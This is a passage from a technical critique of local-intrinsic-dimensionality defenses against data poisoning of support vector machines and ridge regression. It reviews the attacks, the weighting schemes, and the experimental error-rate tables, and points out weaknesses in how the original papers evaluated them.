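| t with γ = 0.1 | 2.12 | 0.47 |
| True transformed distance, γ = 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.69 |

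The kernel distance makes the flip harder to detect at γ = 0.01 and reverses the order of the two values at γ = 0.1. The theorem explains both effects. The other class is farther away, so its K-LID is smaller relative to its LID, and a larger γ increases the difference. The true transformed distance makes the flip easier to detect.

When all the neighbours are far away relative to the kernel's width, K-LID is approximately

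1 / [γ × the average of (Δ_max² − Δ_i²)].

This expression depends on absolute gaps between squared distances. Doubling all the distances would cut it to a quarter but leave plain LID unchanged. K-LID therefore partly measures distance, which can be useful.

Suppose a point has neighbours in its own class at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and neighbours in the other class at 2, 4, 6 and 8. The ratios between distances are the same in both classes, so the point's in-class and out-class LID are both 1.69. Its cross-class LID is therefore 1 whichever label it has, and can't reveal a flipped label. K-LID differs between the classes because the other class is twice as far away. With γ = 0.05, it is 0.71 for the point's own class and 0.44 for the other, which gives a cross-class K-LID of 1.62 with the correct label and 0.62 with the wrong one.

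This sensitivity to distance may explain why Weerasinghe and colleagues got lower error rates on average with K-LID than with plain LID, even if the kernel did not move the classes further apart. Their comparison also favours K-LID because they tune γ specifically to separate attacked points from clean ones, and plain LID has no such setting. A simpler score could also use absolute distance, such as the distance to the k-th neighbour in the point's own class divided by the distance to the k-th neighbour in the other class. In the example, this score would be 0.5 for the correct label and 2 for the wrong one. They report no comparison with such a score.

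### From K-LID to a weight

The defender has to choose γ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With a large γ, only points close together count as similar. Weerasinghe and colleagues choose γ by exhaustive search, separately for each class. For each candidate, they compute the cross-class K-LID of the training points and estimate two probability densities of these values, p_n for the clean points and p_f for the attacked ones. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each observed value and averages the curves. (This "kernel" is unrelated to the SVM's.) In the thesis version, Weerasinghe set the width of the bell curves to 0.15.

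They then compare the two densities with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)),

and keep the γ that makes it largest. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. If clean points fall into low, middle and high ranges of K-LID with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and attacked points with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it is about 1.17. It would also be 1.17 if the clean points had the high values and the attacked points the low ones. The search could therefore settle on a γ that reverses the usual order, as γ = 0.1 did in the table.

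The SVM has its own γ, which Weerasinghe and colleagues choose by cross-validation (testing candidate settings on held-out parts of the training data). They may therefore measure K-LID with a quite different kernel from the one that determines the decision boundary. This is another reason to doubt that K-LID benefits from the SVM's separation of the classes.

With γ fixed, each K-LID value z has a likelihood ratio:

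Λ(z) = p_n(z) / p_f(z).

A ratio of 5 means that values around z are five times as common among clean points as among attacked ones. The ratio has no upper limit and becomes enormous where p_f is close to zero, so they clip it at a threshold that depends on the dataset. They rescale the clipped ratios to lie between 0.1 and 1, and fit a smooth curve to them:

β = 0.55 − 0.45 tanh(az − d).

The tanh function rises from −1 to 1, so the weight β stays between 0.1 and 1. The constant a sets how steeply the curve falls, and the weight is 0.55 where z = d/a. With a = 2 and d = 3, points with K-LID values of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 get weights of about 0.98, 0.55 and 0.12. Because the weight can't exceed 1, an attacked point whose K-LID looks normal never gets extra influence. The lower limit is an arbitrary small positive value, since a weight of 0 would discard the point.

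Weerasinghe and colleagues say that the smooth curve neutralizes the effects of the density estimates and the clipping threshold. The curve cannot do this completely, because they fit it to ratios that have already been clipped. For example, suppose linear rescaling maps a ratio of 0 to 0.1 and the threshold to 1. A K-LID value that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1, so its weight is 0.19 if the threshold is 10 but 0.55 if the threshold is 2.

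The likelihood ratio also leaves out the poison rate. When an attacker controls 10% of the points, a point with a ratio of 1 is still nine times as likely to be clean as poisoned. Only a point with a ratio below 1/9 is more likely to be poisoned than clean. The method can therefore give low weights to many points that are probably clean. A defender would need an estimate of the poison rate to correct for this.

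The curve is also limited because it either falls throughout or rises throughout. If an attack gives some points an unusually high K-LID and others an unusually low one, no choice of a and d assigns low weights to both groups.

### How the weight limits a point's influence

The defender now trains a weighted SVM by minimizing

½‖w‖² + C Σ β_i ξ_i,

subject to y_i(⟨w, Φ(x_i)⟩ + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every point, where y_i is the point's label. The only difference from an ordinary SVM is the factor β_i, which makes slack cheaper for suspicious points. In an equivalent form of the problem, called the dual, each point has a multiplier α_i. Training then maximizes

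Σ α_i − ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j),

subject to 0 ≤ α_i ≤ Cβ_i and Σ α_i y_i = 0.

The trained SVM gives a new point x the score Σ α_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b. Each training point contributes in proportion to its multiplier α_i, which is at most Cβ_i. Since the radial kernel never exceeds 1, the contribution is also at most Cβ_i. The multiplier has this limit because each unit of slack adds Cβ_i to the quantity that training minimizes. If correcting a point's violation would take a multiplier above Cβ_i, leaving the slack in place gives a lower total.

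Any point with slack in the final solution, such as a flipped point deep inside the wrong class, has its multiplier at the cap. Ten such points with a weight of 0.1 have the same total multiplier as one fully weighted point at its cap. A correctly labelled point well outside the margin has a multiplier of zero, so giving it a low weight does not change the boundary.

The weight β_i caps a point's multiplier at Cβ_i, so it restricts the point directly only if the multiplier would otherwise exceed that cap. The same weight can therefore protect one SVM much better than another, depending on C. In the experiments, C is about 0.4 for the radio data and 1.47 for MNIST, but 1,024 for three of the benchmark datasets, Acoustic, Seismic and Splice. Reducing a point's weight from 1 to 0.1 lowers its cap from 1.47 to 0.147 on MNIST and from 1,024 to 102.4 on Acoustic, where a point whose multiplier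 was 50 could keep that value.

The defense is selective only if the weights differ between points. Giving every point a weight of 0.2 is the same as training an ordinary SVM with C divided by five. Weerasinghe and colleagues observe that roughly this happens when the two densities overlap heavily. Nearly all points then get a similar low weight, which leaves an undefended SVM with a poorly chosen C.

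### Where the reference densities come from

The method needs the densities p_n and p_f, but a defender with a poisoned dataset doesn't know which points to use for estimating each one. Weerasinghe and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by assuming what they call a grey-box setting. Their algorithm takes only the contaminated training set as input, but one of its steps computes separate K-LID values for the flipped and unflipped points, which requires knowing which labels the attack changed.

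Weerasinghe stresses that the weighting step needs only the two distributions, not the identity of the attacked points, but the learner must first obtain those distributions. The thesis plots clean points labelled −1 against points flipped to −1, at flip rates of 17% and 30%, which requires knowing which points were flipped. The experiments therefore test the weighting under more favourable conditions than most defenders would have.

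Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest other ways to obtain the densities without this knowledge. One is to simulate an attack by changing some labels or features and then measuring K-LID. The simulation is imperfect if the data are already poisoned. Suppose an attacker has flipped 20% of the labels and the defender then flips a random sample of points. One in five of the defender's flips restores a correct label, and one in five of the points assumed to be clean is actually flipped. Even if truly flipped and clean points never had the same K-LID, the estimated likelihood ratio would only range from 0.25 to 4, though it would still rank the points correctly. But if the defender flips 20% of the points, 32% of the labels end up wrong, slightly more than the rate at which Weerasinghe and colleagues saw heavy overlap.

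A bigger difficulty is that the simulated attack has to resemble the real one. Weerasinghe and colleagues point out that the learner needs to know only the K-LID distributions, not the type of attack, but those distributions depend on the attack. In the example on the line, flipping the point farthest from the other class gave a cross-class LID of 4.65, flipping the nearest gave 2.25, and flipping two adjacent points gave 0.60 and 0.88. A defender who simulates isolated flips far from the boundary would learn to distrust values above about 2 and would miss the adjacent pair. An attacker might also choose points whose K-LID values resemble those of clean points, a possibility that Weerasinghe and colleagues leave to future work.

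Another suggestion is to assume the densities from domain knowledge or earlier experience. K-LID values depend on γ, k and the batch size as well as the data, so an expert in radio traffic, for example, would have little basis for guessing them. Measurements from an earlier attack on the same system would be more useful if the data and the attacker's methods had not changed much since.

The remaining suggestion is to have an expert identify attacked and clean points in part of the dataset. This avoids guessing at the attack, but it may yield very few examples. Four of the benchmark training sets have 500 points each. If an attacker has flipped 10% of the labels and an expert checks 100 randomly chosen points, the expert will find about ten flips, perhaps five in each class. Five values are too few to estimate a density reliably. Weerasinghe and colleagues motivate their defense partly by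 the difficulty of inspecting communications data by hand, so expert labelling would be hardest in the application they designed the defense for.

The public code, *LID SVM*, demonstrates the method on a toy dataset against alfa, an attack that searches for the label flips that most increase the SVM's error. To use the method on other data, a defender needs a source for the two densities. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), who present a competing defense in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, consider weighting by local dimension promising but object that it relies on accurate LID estimates, which take a lot of computation. Better estimates would not remove the need for reference densities, because even an exact K-LID value is evidence of poisoning only if the defender knows how common such values are among attacked and clean points.

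## How the weighted support vector machine performed

Weerasinghe and colleagues tested K-LID-SVM on six datasets against eight attacks. It made fewer errors than an undefended SVM against every label-flipping attack on every dataset. But the average improvement was under 4 percentage points, and an older method that uses no information about the attack did equally well on average across five of the six datasets.

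### Datasets and measurements

The datasets are small because the attacks take too much computation on large ones. Four of them, Acoustic, Ijcnn1, Seismic and Splice, come from the website of LibSVM, an SVM software package, and have 500 training and 500 test points each. The MNIST digits supply 1,500 training and 500 test points. The sixth dataset, OMNeT, has 364 training and 91 test points.

They designed the defense for OMNeT, which is simulated radio traffic. They placed civilian and malicious transmitters at random and added interference and background noise. The listeners cannot read the encrypted messages, so the SVM has to classify each transmitter from 39 numbers. These are the duration, length and spacing of its messages, averaged over each of 12 five-minute periods, plus its frequency, bandwidth and bit rate.

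For each attack, they raised the fraction of attacked points from 0% to 30% and measured the percentage of test points the trained SVM misclassified. Their published figures are averages over all the rates, including 0%, so an average of 17% can include an error below 1% without an attack and above 30% at the highest rate.

### The attacks

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, a paper that first appeared in 2015, describe all five label-flipping attacks:

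- In the random attack, the attacker flips labels chosen at random.
- In the nearest attack, the attacker flips the points closest to the decision boundary of an SVM trained on clean data.
- In the farfirst attack, the attacker flips the points farthest from that boundary.
- In alfa, the attacker looks for labels that the clean SVM fits badly but a retrained SVM can fit well.
- In alfa-tilt, the attacker looks for the flips that rotate the boundary most.

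An attacker can't try every combination, since there are about 2 × 10^69 ways to choose 50 labels out of 500. alfa avoids this search by allowing partial flips. It alternates between training an SVM on the partly flipped labels and choosing the flips that best suit this SVM. When the process converges, the attacker flips the labels with the largest partial flips. alfa-tilt generates many candidate sets, favouring points that the clean SVM classifies confidently, and keeps the best one.

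The simple farfirst attack is almost as harmful as alfa. Averaged over the six datasets, the undefended SVM's error was 31.3% under farfirst, 31.4% under alfa and 33.5% under alfa-tilt, but about 20% to 21% under the nearest and random attacks. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that flipping labels near the decision boundary moves it less than flipping labels farther away.

Random label flips are often a weak test of a defense. On MNIST, the undefended SVM kept its error near 1% even with 30% of the labels flipped. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports an SVM whose accuracy barely changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. An SVM can't tolerate that many random flips between two classes of equal size, because most labels in each class would then be wrong.

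The other three attacks change features:

- PA is the poisoning attack of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. The attacker moves a point step by step in the direction that most increases the trained SVM's error on held-out data.
- In RA, the restrained attack, the attacker moves each malicious point part of the way towards a chosen innocent one.
- In CG, the coordinate greedy attack, the attacker changes one feature at a time to make a malicious point look harmless while keeping the changes small.

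### The rival defenses

LS-SVM, the least-squares SVM that Suykens and Vandewalle introduced in 1999, penalizes the squared difference between a training point's score and its label. Every point then has some influence on the boundary, which is meant to stop the SVM from relying too heavily on a few. The drawback is that a flipped point deep inside the wrong class gets a large multiplier, because multipliers in LS-SVM grow in proportion to the point's error, while those in an ordinary SVM can't exceed C.

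LN-SVM, the label-noise-robust SVM, comes from a 2011 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*. It assumes that each label was flipped independently with the same probability μ. The expected product of two points' labels is then multiplied by (1 − 2μ)², so LN-SVM multiplies the kernel values between different points by the same factor. The experiments used μ = 0.15, which gives a factor of 0.49. The assumption suits random flips better than flips an attacker chose.

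CURIE (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) filters the data before training. It groups points by their features, then removes outliers within each group, measuring distance by both features and labels. Weerasinghe and colleagues tested it only against the three attacks that change features, so neither competing method in the label-flipping experiments is designed to identify the flipped points.

### Results against flipped labels

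These are the error rates, in percent, under alfa-tilt, the attack that did the most damage to the undefended SVM. The last row covers all 30 combinations of dataset and label-flipping attack.

| Dataset | No defense | LS-SVM | LN-SVM | K-LID-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.13 | 16.76 | 17.00 | 6.64 |
| Acoustic | 43.87 | 43.78 | 43.03 | 40.72 |
| Ijcnn1 | 32.60 | 26.00 | 36.47 | 27.05 |
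| Seismic | 33.93 | 31.90 | 46.21 | 30.26 |
| Splice | 30.47 | 30.58 | 43.28 | 26.64 |
| OMNeT | 42.79 | 22.81 | 33.41 | 37.68 |
| Mean, alfa-tilt | 33.47 | 28.64 | 36.57 | 28.17 |
| Mean, all five attacks | 27.44 | 25.42 | 31.41 | 23.69 |

K-LID-SVM's best result was on MNIST, where it removed nearly two-thirds of the errors that alfa-tilt had caused. On Acoustic it lowered the error by only about 3 percentage points, to 41%, which is not much better than guessing.

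The mean reduction over the 30 combinations is about 3.8 percentage points. The abstract states that the defense reduces error rates "substantially (10% on average)", but the reduction reached 10 percentage points in only one combination, MNIST under alfa-tilt. The abstract's figure would be defensible as a relative reduction, since the mean reduction is about 14% of the undefended error. But the paper elsewhere gives differences between error rates in percentage points, and its list of contributions uses the vaguer phrase "up to 10% on average".

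K-LID-SVM had the lowest error in 21 of the 30 combinations, LS-SVM in eight and LN-SVM in one. K-LID-SVM's lead over LS-SVM in average error depends on MNIST, where LS-SVM did worse than the undefended SVM. On the other five datasets, both methods averaged 27.6% error, compared with 30.9% for the undefended SVM.

LS-SVM did especially well on the radio data, where it beat K-LID-SVM under farfirst, alfa and alfa-tilt. (The paper's text gives its lead under alfa as 1 percentage point, but the results table gives 6.44 points.) LS-SVM's error on these data was lower under alfa-tilt than under random flips (22.81% against 27.85%), possibly because an attacker using alfa-tilt chooses flips to mislead an ordinary SVM, and these may not be the worst flips for a least-squares one. K-LID-SVM may benefit in the same way, since none of the attackers in these experiments chose flips to defeat it.

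K-LID-SVM also had more information than the other methods in this comparison. Its weights came from densities that could be estimated only by knowing which points the attacker had changed. LS-SVM had no such information, and LN-SVM had only a fixed guess at the flip rate.

Some of the figures for the competing methods may contain mistakes. LS-SVM's error on MNIST is 16.76% under both alfa and alfa-tilt, and LN-SVM also has identical figures for the two attacks on MNIST and on OMNeT. Two attacks that choose different flips would be unlikely to produce three exact matches. Small differences between methods are also weak evidence. With 500 test points and an error near 30%, a single measurement has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Averaging over attack rates and comparing methods on the same test points reduce this uncertainty, but the averages are published without error estimates.

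### Results against altered features

Changing features did much less damage than the stronger label-flipping attacks. These are the mean error rates over the six datasets, in percent:

| Attack | No defense | LS-SVM | CURIE | K-LID-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | 20.1 | 18.5 | 19.9 | 18.9 |
| RA | 18.6 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 16.2 |
| CG | 18.2 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 15.9 |

On MNIST, the undefended SVM's error stayed near 1% under all three attacks. Weerasinghe and colleagues point out that PA and CG choose each poisoned point separately and so cannot coordinate several points. PA also stops at the first peak it reaches in the SVM's error, which may be far below the highest. The low error also reflects the aims of RA and CG, in which the attacker disguises malicious points and does not directly search for the changes that would most harm the retrained SVM.

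The attacks did so little damage that K-LID-SVM lowered the mean error by only 1.9 percentage points. On OMNeT, it did slightly worse than no defense under the RA and CG attacks.

K-LID-SVM's gain on Seismic under RA, one of its largest, probably has little to do with poisoning. The undefended SVM's error rose by 5.4 percentage points as the attack rate went from 0% to 30%, and it averaged 24.77% over all rates. If the error rose steadily, it was at least 19.4% on clean data. K-LID-SVM averaged 18.24% under attack, which is lower than the undefended SVM's error with no attack.

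A likely explanation is the constant C, which was 1,024 for Seismic. A C this large heavily penalizes the SVM for failing to fit any training label, including labels that are wrong or unrepresentative. K-LID-SVM's weights never exceed 1, so they lower the effective C for nearly all points. A defender could get some of this benefit by choosing a smaller C, without measuring local dimension. To separate the effect of a lower C from that of weighting by local dimension, an experimenter could choose C again for each poisoned dataset, or give every point the same low weight. The published comparisons include neither test.

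### When the densities overlap

Lowering C uniformly does not always help. Weerasinghe and colleagues also weighted the SVM with plain LID and compared it with K-LID under alfa on Acoustic and MNIST. On Acoustic, plain LID could do worse than no defense. They attribute this to heavy overlap between the LID values of flipped and clean points, which makes the weights nearly uniform. The effect is then the same as replacing a carefully chosen C with a worse one.

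K-LID has the same problem when the attacker flips many labels. Weerasinghe and colleagues plot its values on Splice at a flip rate of 30%, where the densities overlap so much that the weights are nearly uniform. This is the main reason they suggest for K-LID-SVM's higher error rates at 30%.

The size of the random batches helps explain the overlap. Suppose the two classes are equal in size and the attacker flips 5% of each at random. A batch of 100 has about 50 points with any given label, of which two or three are flipped. If k is 10, most of a flipped point's nearest same-label neighbours must be unflipped points from the other class, which are far away. At a flip rate of 30%, about 15 of the 50 are flipped, and they all come from the same original class. A flipped point's ten nearest same-label neighbours may then all be other flipped points, in which case its in-class K-LID looks normal.

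### The radio network

In the radio application, five listeners can either send all their data to one computer or train a shared SVM by exchanging only support vectors, the training points that determine the boundary. Under alfa, the distributed version exchanged 44% fewer data points than the centralized one, but its accuracy was 3.07 percentage points lower on average. The 44% figure doesn't include the multipliers that accompany the support vectors.

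Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that accuracy is lower because the distributed SVM solves only an approximation of the original training problem and because each listener has fewer points for estimating local dimension. Splitting 364 training points among five listeners leaves about 73 each, fewer than the 100 in a normal batch. On these data, K-LID weighting had cut the error under alfa by about 9 percentage points, so distributing the training loses roughly a third of that gain.

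### Untested conditions

The biggest gap in the evaluation is that Weerasinghe and colleagues did not estimate the reference densities from one attack, such as random flips, and then test the defense against another, such as alfa-tilt, as a realistic test would. It is also unclear how much the defense hurts performance on clean data, since at an attack rate of 0% there are no attacked points from which to estimate a density.

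They also left out two of the attacks that Xiao and colleagues had proposed. In one, called correlated clusters, the attacker builds up groups of flips that do more harm together. On artificial data with a curved boundary, flipping 20 of 200 labels this way raised an SVM's error from 2.5% to 21.75%. Such groups are a harder test for a defense that weights each point separately.

The comparison also lacks a simple check of neighbours' labels. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes a filter that looks at each point's ten nearest neighbours and rejects the point if at least about 60% of them share a different label. This filter needs no reference densities and looks for the same thing as cross-class LID, a point that sits among the other class. Without it, readers cannot tell how much local dimension adds. Such filters have trouble in high dimensions,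 where distances become less informative, but K-LID also depends on distances.

Most of the datasets had only 500 training points, so the experiments provide little evidence about larger ones, where random batches of 100 would make the neighbourhoods much less local.

Little independent evidence fills these gaps. The 2019 thesis and the 2020 paper contain identical error rates, so they count as one set of experiments. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) published a journal version as *Defending Support Vector Machines Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes K-LID-SVM as more stable than competing methods but relies on the original experiments.

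*Defending SVMs against poisoning attacks* (2021), which studies other defenses, argues that most robust SVMs either fail against deliberate attacks or rely on strong assumptions about the data or the attacker. K-LID-SVM makes this kind of assumption when it uses reference densities. Weerasinghe concedes in the thesis that needing such knowledge limits the weighting scheme's practical use, and gives this as the reason for developing a regression defense that makes no assumptions about the attack.

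## Regression: comparing a point's local dimension with its neighbours'

Training points in regression have no classes, so a defender cannot compute in-class or cross-class LID. In their 2020 paper on regression, Weerasinghe and colleagues instead compare each point's LID with those of its nearest neighbours. They propose a baseline defense that requires knowing how poisoned points' values are distributed and an "attack unaware" one that does not. In the abstract, they report that the second has up to 76% lower mean squared error (MSE, the average squared gap between prediction and true value) than an undefended ridge model, but it barely helped on simulated radio data.

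### Poisoning a continuous label

An attacker who mislabels a point in a two-class problem has only one wrong label to choose, but in regression the attacker can pick any plausible value and adjust it together with the features. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) designed such an attack in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. They scale all features and responses (the numbers to predict) to between 0 and 1. The attacker copies random training points and changes each response y in one of two ways. Inverse flipping replaces y with 1 − y, and boundary flipping rounds 1 − y to 0 or 1. A response of 0.3 becomes 0.7 under inverse flipping and 1 under boundary flipping. If the model still predicted 0.3, the squared errors would be 0.16 and 0.49, so boundary flipping influences the fit more.

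The attacker then improves the poisoned points one at a time, moving each in the direction that most increases the retrained model's error. For linear regression without a penalty on large weights, the gradient for a poisoned point's response is

(2/n) [f(x, θ) − f(x, θ′)],

where n is the number of clean points, f(x, θ) is the poisoned model's prediction at the point and f(x, θ′) is the clean model's. If the poison has already raised the prediction there, the attacker raises the response further. Adjusting responses as well as features helped make the attack up to 6.83 times as damaging, measured by MSE, as one adapted from classification. On data for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, a 20% poison rate changed a ridge model's prediction for the median patient by 151%.

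An attacker can also leave the features unchanged. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) proposes an attack called Flip, which takes points from a similar dataset and moves their responses to the far end of the allowed range. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model. Adding 2% poisoned points to the warfarin data raised ridge regression's mean absolute error from 8.49 to 10.99. The data came from 59 contributors, so 2% is roughly one contributor's share.

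### The neighbourhood ratio

A single cut-off on LID fails when clean regions differ in dimension. The neighbourhood LID ratio (N-LID) corrects for this by dividing the average LID of a point's k nearest neighbours by the point's own LID:

N-LID(x) = [(1/k) Σ LID(x_i)] / LID(x).

Take the earlier case of clean points with an LID of 3 in one region and 12 in another:

| Point | Own LID | Neighbours' average LID | N-LID |
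|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, first region | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Clean, second region | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Poisoned, first region | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Poisoned, second region | 4 | 12 | 3 |

Both poisoned points have LIDs between the two clean values, but their N-LIDs are clearly different from 1.

The poisoned point from the thesis by Weerasinghe, with its LID of 5.22, has an N-LID of 2.89. Three of its ten neighbours have LIDs between 4.8 and 5.7, so the point's own LID isn't unusual even within its neighbourhood. (Those three may be poisoned too.)

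Weerasinghe and colleagues treat a high N-LID, meaning an LID that is low compared with the neighbours', as the sign of poisoning. This conflicts with their explanation that the attacker moves a point away from the normal data. In the earlier example, the point pushed 10 units off a line had an LID of 16.4. Its neighbours average about 1.3, so its N-LID is only 0.08.

The conflict may come from the local outlier factor, the score they used as a model. It divides the average density around a point's neighbours by the density around the point. An isolated point has a low density, so its score is high. But it also has a high LID, so replacing density with LID gives it a low score.

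In their experiments, the poisoned points tended to have higher N-LIDs than clean ones. A possible reason is that the poisoned points lay close together, since a few very near neighbours lower a point's LID. Jagielski and colleagues observed that the most effective poisoning points are near the corners of the feature range, and used this in a faster attack, StatP, which rounds every feature to 0 or 1. Müller and colleagues describe the result as a few isolated clusters. An attacker who spread the points out might produce low N-LIDs instead. In *Closing the BIG-LID*, which covers nonlinear regression, Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues treat points with high LIDs as suspect, the opposite of the rule here.

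Like plain LID, N-LID uses only the features, so a poisoned point from the Flip attack should look normal. The experiments do not include such an attack.

### From N-LID to a weight

Both defenses multiply each point's squared error by a weight when training the ridge model. The baseline sets the weights by applying the SVM defense's likelihood-ratio method to N-LID, so it needs the N-LID distributions of both clean and poisoned points.

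The attack-unaware defense needs neither distribution. The defender rescales the N-LIDs so that the smallest becomes v = 0 and the largest v = 1, then applies a fixed function that falls from a weight of 1 to a weight of 0. Weerasinghe and colleagues tried three:

| Rescaled N-LID, v | Concave: 1 − v² | Linear: 1 − v | Convex: 1 − √(2v − v²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
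| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

(The paper prints the linear function as 1/v, which would give weights above 1. Its description fits 1 − v.)

The concave function preserves clean points but lets more poison through, and the convex one does the reverse. The convex function worked best, with an average MSE 58% lower on house prices, 51% lower on computer hardware, 47% lower on radio data and 9% lower on loans. Weerasinghe and colleagues attribute this to the redundancy in linear regression data, which lets a model lose many clean points without much harm. They chose the convex function based on errors on the same datasets they then used to compare it with other defenses, so its results may look slightly better than they should.

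This defense assumes that poisoned points have high N-LIDs, although it is described as making no assumptions about the attack. If that assumption is wrong, the weights do harm. In the line example, the displaced point has the lowest N-LID and gets a weight of 1, while the convex function gives ordinary points on the line weights below 0.05.

Rescaling by the smallest and largest values is also fragile. Suppose the N-LIDs range from 0.5 to 2.5 and the poisoned points have an N-LID of 2.5, which gives them a weight of 0. If the attacker adds one point with an N-LID of 4.5, the weight of the other poisoned points under the convex function rises to 0.13.

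As with the SVM, some of the benefit could come from the weights being low overall, which here acts like a larger λ. The comparison doesn't test this because it doesn't include an unweighted ridge model with a larger λ.

### TRIM and other rivals

The main rival is TRIM, the defense that Jagielski and colleagues proposed alongside their attack. It uses prediction errors instead of distances between points. Given the number of clean points n, the defender:

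1. fits a model to n randomly chosen training points;
2. computes the model's error on every training point;
3. refits the model to the n points with the smallest errors;
4. repeats the last two steps until the loss stops changing.

TRIM has a partial guarantee. Let α be the number of poisoned points divided by n. For the best possible choice of n points, the fitted model's MSE on some (1 − α)n of the clean points is at most 1/(1 − α) times the training loss of a model fitted to clean data. At a poison rate of 20%, α is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33. The bound doesn't cover the remaining clean points, and TRIM may not find the best choice. If the first fit is already skewed towards the poisoned points, their errors can be small enough that TRIM keeps them in every round.

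In Jagielski and colleagues' own tests, TRIM kept the MSE within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. Weerasinghe and colleagues could not reproduce this and found a likely reason in the code, which stored the poisoned points after the clean ones. TRIM began with the first n rows instead of a random selection, so its first fit used exactly the clean data. Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows before running TRIM.

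TRIM also needs an estimate of the poison rate. Müller and colleagues added 4% poison to three datasets and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. TRIM left poison in the data when the guess was too low and removed useful clean points when it was too high. Their improved version, iTrim, searches for the rate.

The other two competing methods come from robust statistics, which deals mainly with accidental errors. Huber regression penalizes large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. RANSAC repeatedly fits a model to a random subset of the data and keeps one that agrees with many of the other points.

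### Errors under attack

Weerasinghe and colleagues used five datasets:

- House: sale prices, with 274 features.
- Loan: interest rates on a peer-to-peer lending site, with 88 features.
- OMNeT: risk scores for simulated radio transmitters, with 111 features.
- Grid: the stability of a simulated electrical grid, with 12 features.
- Machine: the performance of computer hardware, with 6 features.

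The training sets have 840 points for House, Loan and Grid, 502 for OMNeT and 125 for Machine. The attacker knows the clean training data and the model's settings, and raises the poison rate from 0% to 20%. These are the changes in average MSE, in percent, relative to an undefended ridge model under the same attack:

| Dataset and attack | N-LID, baseline | N-LID, convex | TRIM | RANSAC | Huber |
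|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, boundary | −87.3 | −66.8 | −38.1 | +53.3 | +99.8 |
| House, inverse | −84.2 | −67.7 | −70.4 | +61.8 | +47.0 |
| Loan, boundary | −7.5 | −12.2 | −1.6 | +33.4 | +22.2 |
| Loan, inverse | −4.8 | −8.6 | −0.7 | +22.6 | +23.9 |
| OMNeT, boundary | −20.5 | +0.3 | +31.8 | +20.4 | +28.6 |
| OMNeT, inverse | −29.4 | −3.5 | +6.8 | +61.6 | +7.2 |
| Grid, boundary | −4.3 | −2.8 | −6.7 | −5.9 | −7.2 |
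| Grid, inverse | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −2.1 |
| Machine, boundary | −80.6 | −76.1 | −86.2 | −70.2 | −35.6 |
| Machine, inverse | −71.6 | −76.6 | −62.0 | −83.4 | −39.6 |

The attack-unaware defense lowered the MSE by 31% on average over the ten tests, compared with 39% for the baseline and 23% for TRIM. It beat TRIM in six tests and lost in four. The 76% figure comes from Machine, the smallest dataset, where TRIM did better against boundary flipping and RANSAC against inverse flipping. Huber regression was the best defense on Grid, though no method helped much there.

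The House results are stronger evidence for N-LID because both N-LID defenses removed about two-thirds or more of the error, while RANSAC and Huber regression increased it. On OMNeT, the application that motivated the research, only the baseline defense helped noticeably. Boundary flipping at a 20% poison rate shifted the risk scores of 45.51% of transmitters by at least 10%, but with the baseline defense no transmitter's score rose by more than 10%. The attack-unaware defense left the average MSE almost unchanged, so a defender without the reference distributions should not expect the same protection.

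Huber regression failed on the larger datasets, but it does not always fail when there are many features. In the warfarin experiment by Müller and colleagues, the Flip attack raised its mean absolute error only from 8.40 to 8.46. Huber regression limits the influence of a false response, but a point with extreme features can pull the fit towards itself until its error looks small. N-LID is used to find unusual features and does not use the response, so the two methods may suit different attacks.

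The paper states that boundary flipping raised the undefended model's MSE by 25.6% on House and 20.75% on Machine. These figures need correcting and are probably multiples mislabelled as percentages. Undoing a 25.6% rise would lower the error by only about 20%, but the baseline lowered it by 87%. The thesis repeats the figures along with the other results, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

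### Transfer to neural networks

Weerasinghe and colleagues also tested whether the weights protect a neural network trained on data poisoned to attack ridge regression. Without a defense, the network's average MSE was 5.61% to 25.34% higher than the undefended ridge model's on four datasets, and 46.67% lower on the Machine dataset. They suggest that the network overfits the poison because it is too flexible for a linear problem.

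With each point's loss multiplied by its baseline weight, the network's MSE stayed nearly constant up to a poison rate of 20%. This supports the paper's claim that the weights work with any model that accepts a weighted loss. But the baseline weights depend on known distributions, so the test does not show that the attack-unaware weights transfer. The attacker also did not optimize the poison against the network.

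### Cost on clean data and running time

With no poison in the data, all the defenses performed about as well as undefended ridge regression. The attack-unaware defense always gives some points low weights, even when every point is clean, so this result depends on the redundancy that Weerasinghe and colleagues describe. They show the result in graphs scaled to the much larger errors under attack, where a modest loss of accuracy would be hard to see. In their later work on nonlinear regression, they warn that the harm from losing clean points can outweigh the benefit of removing poison.

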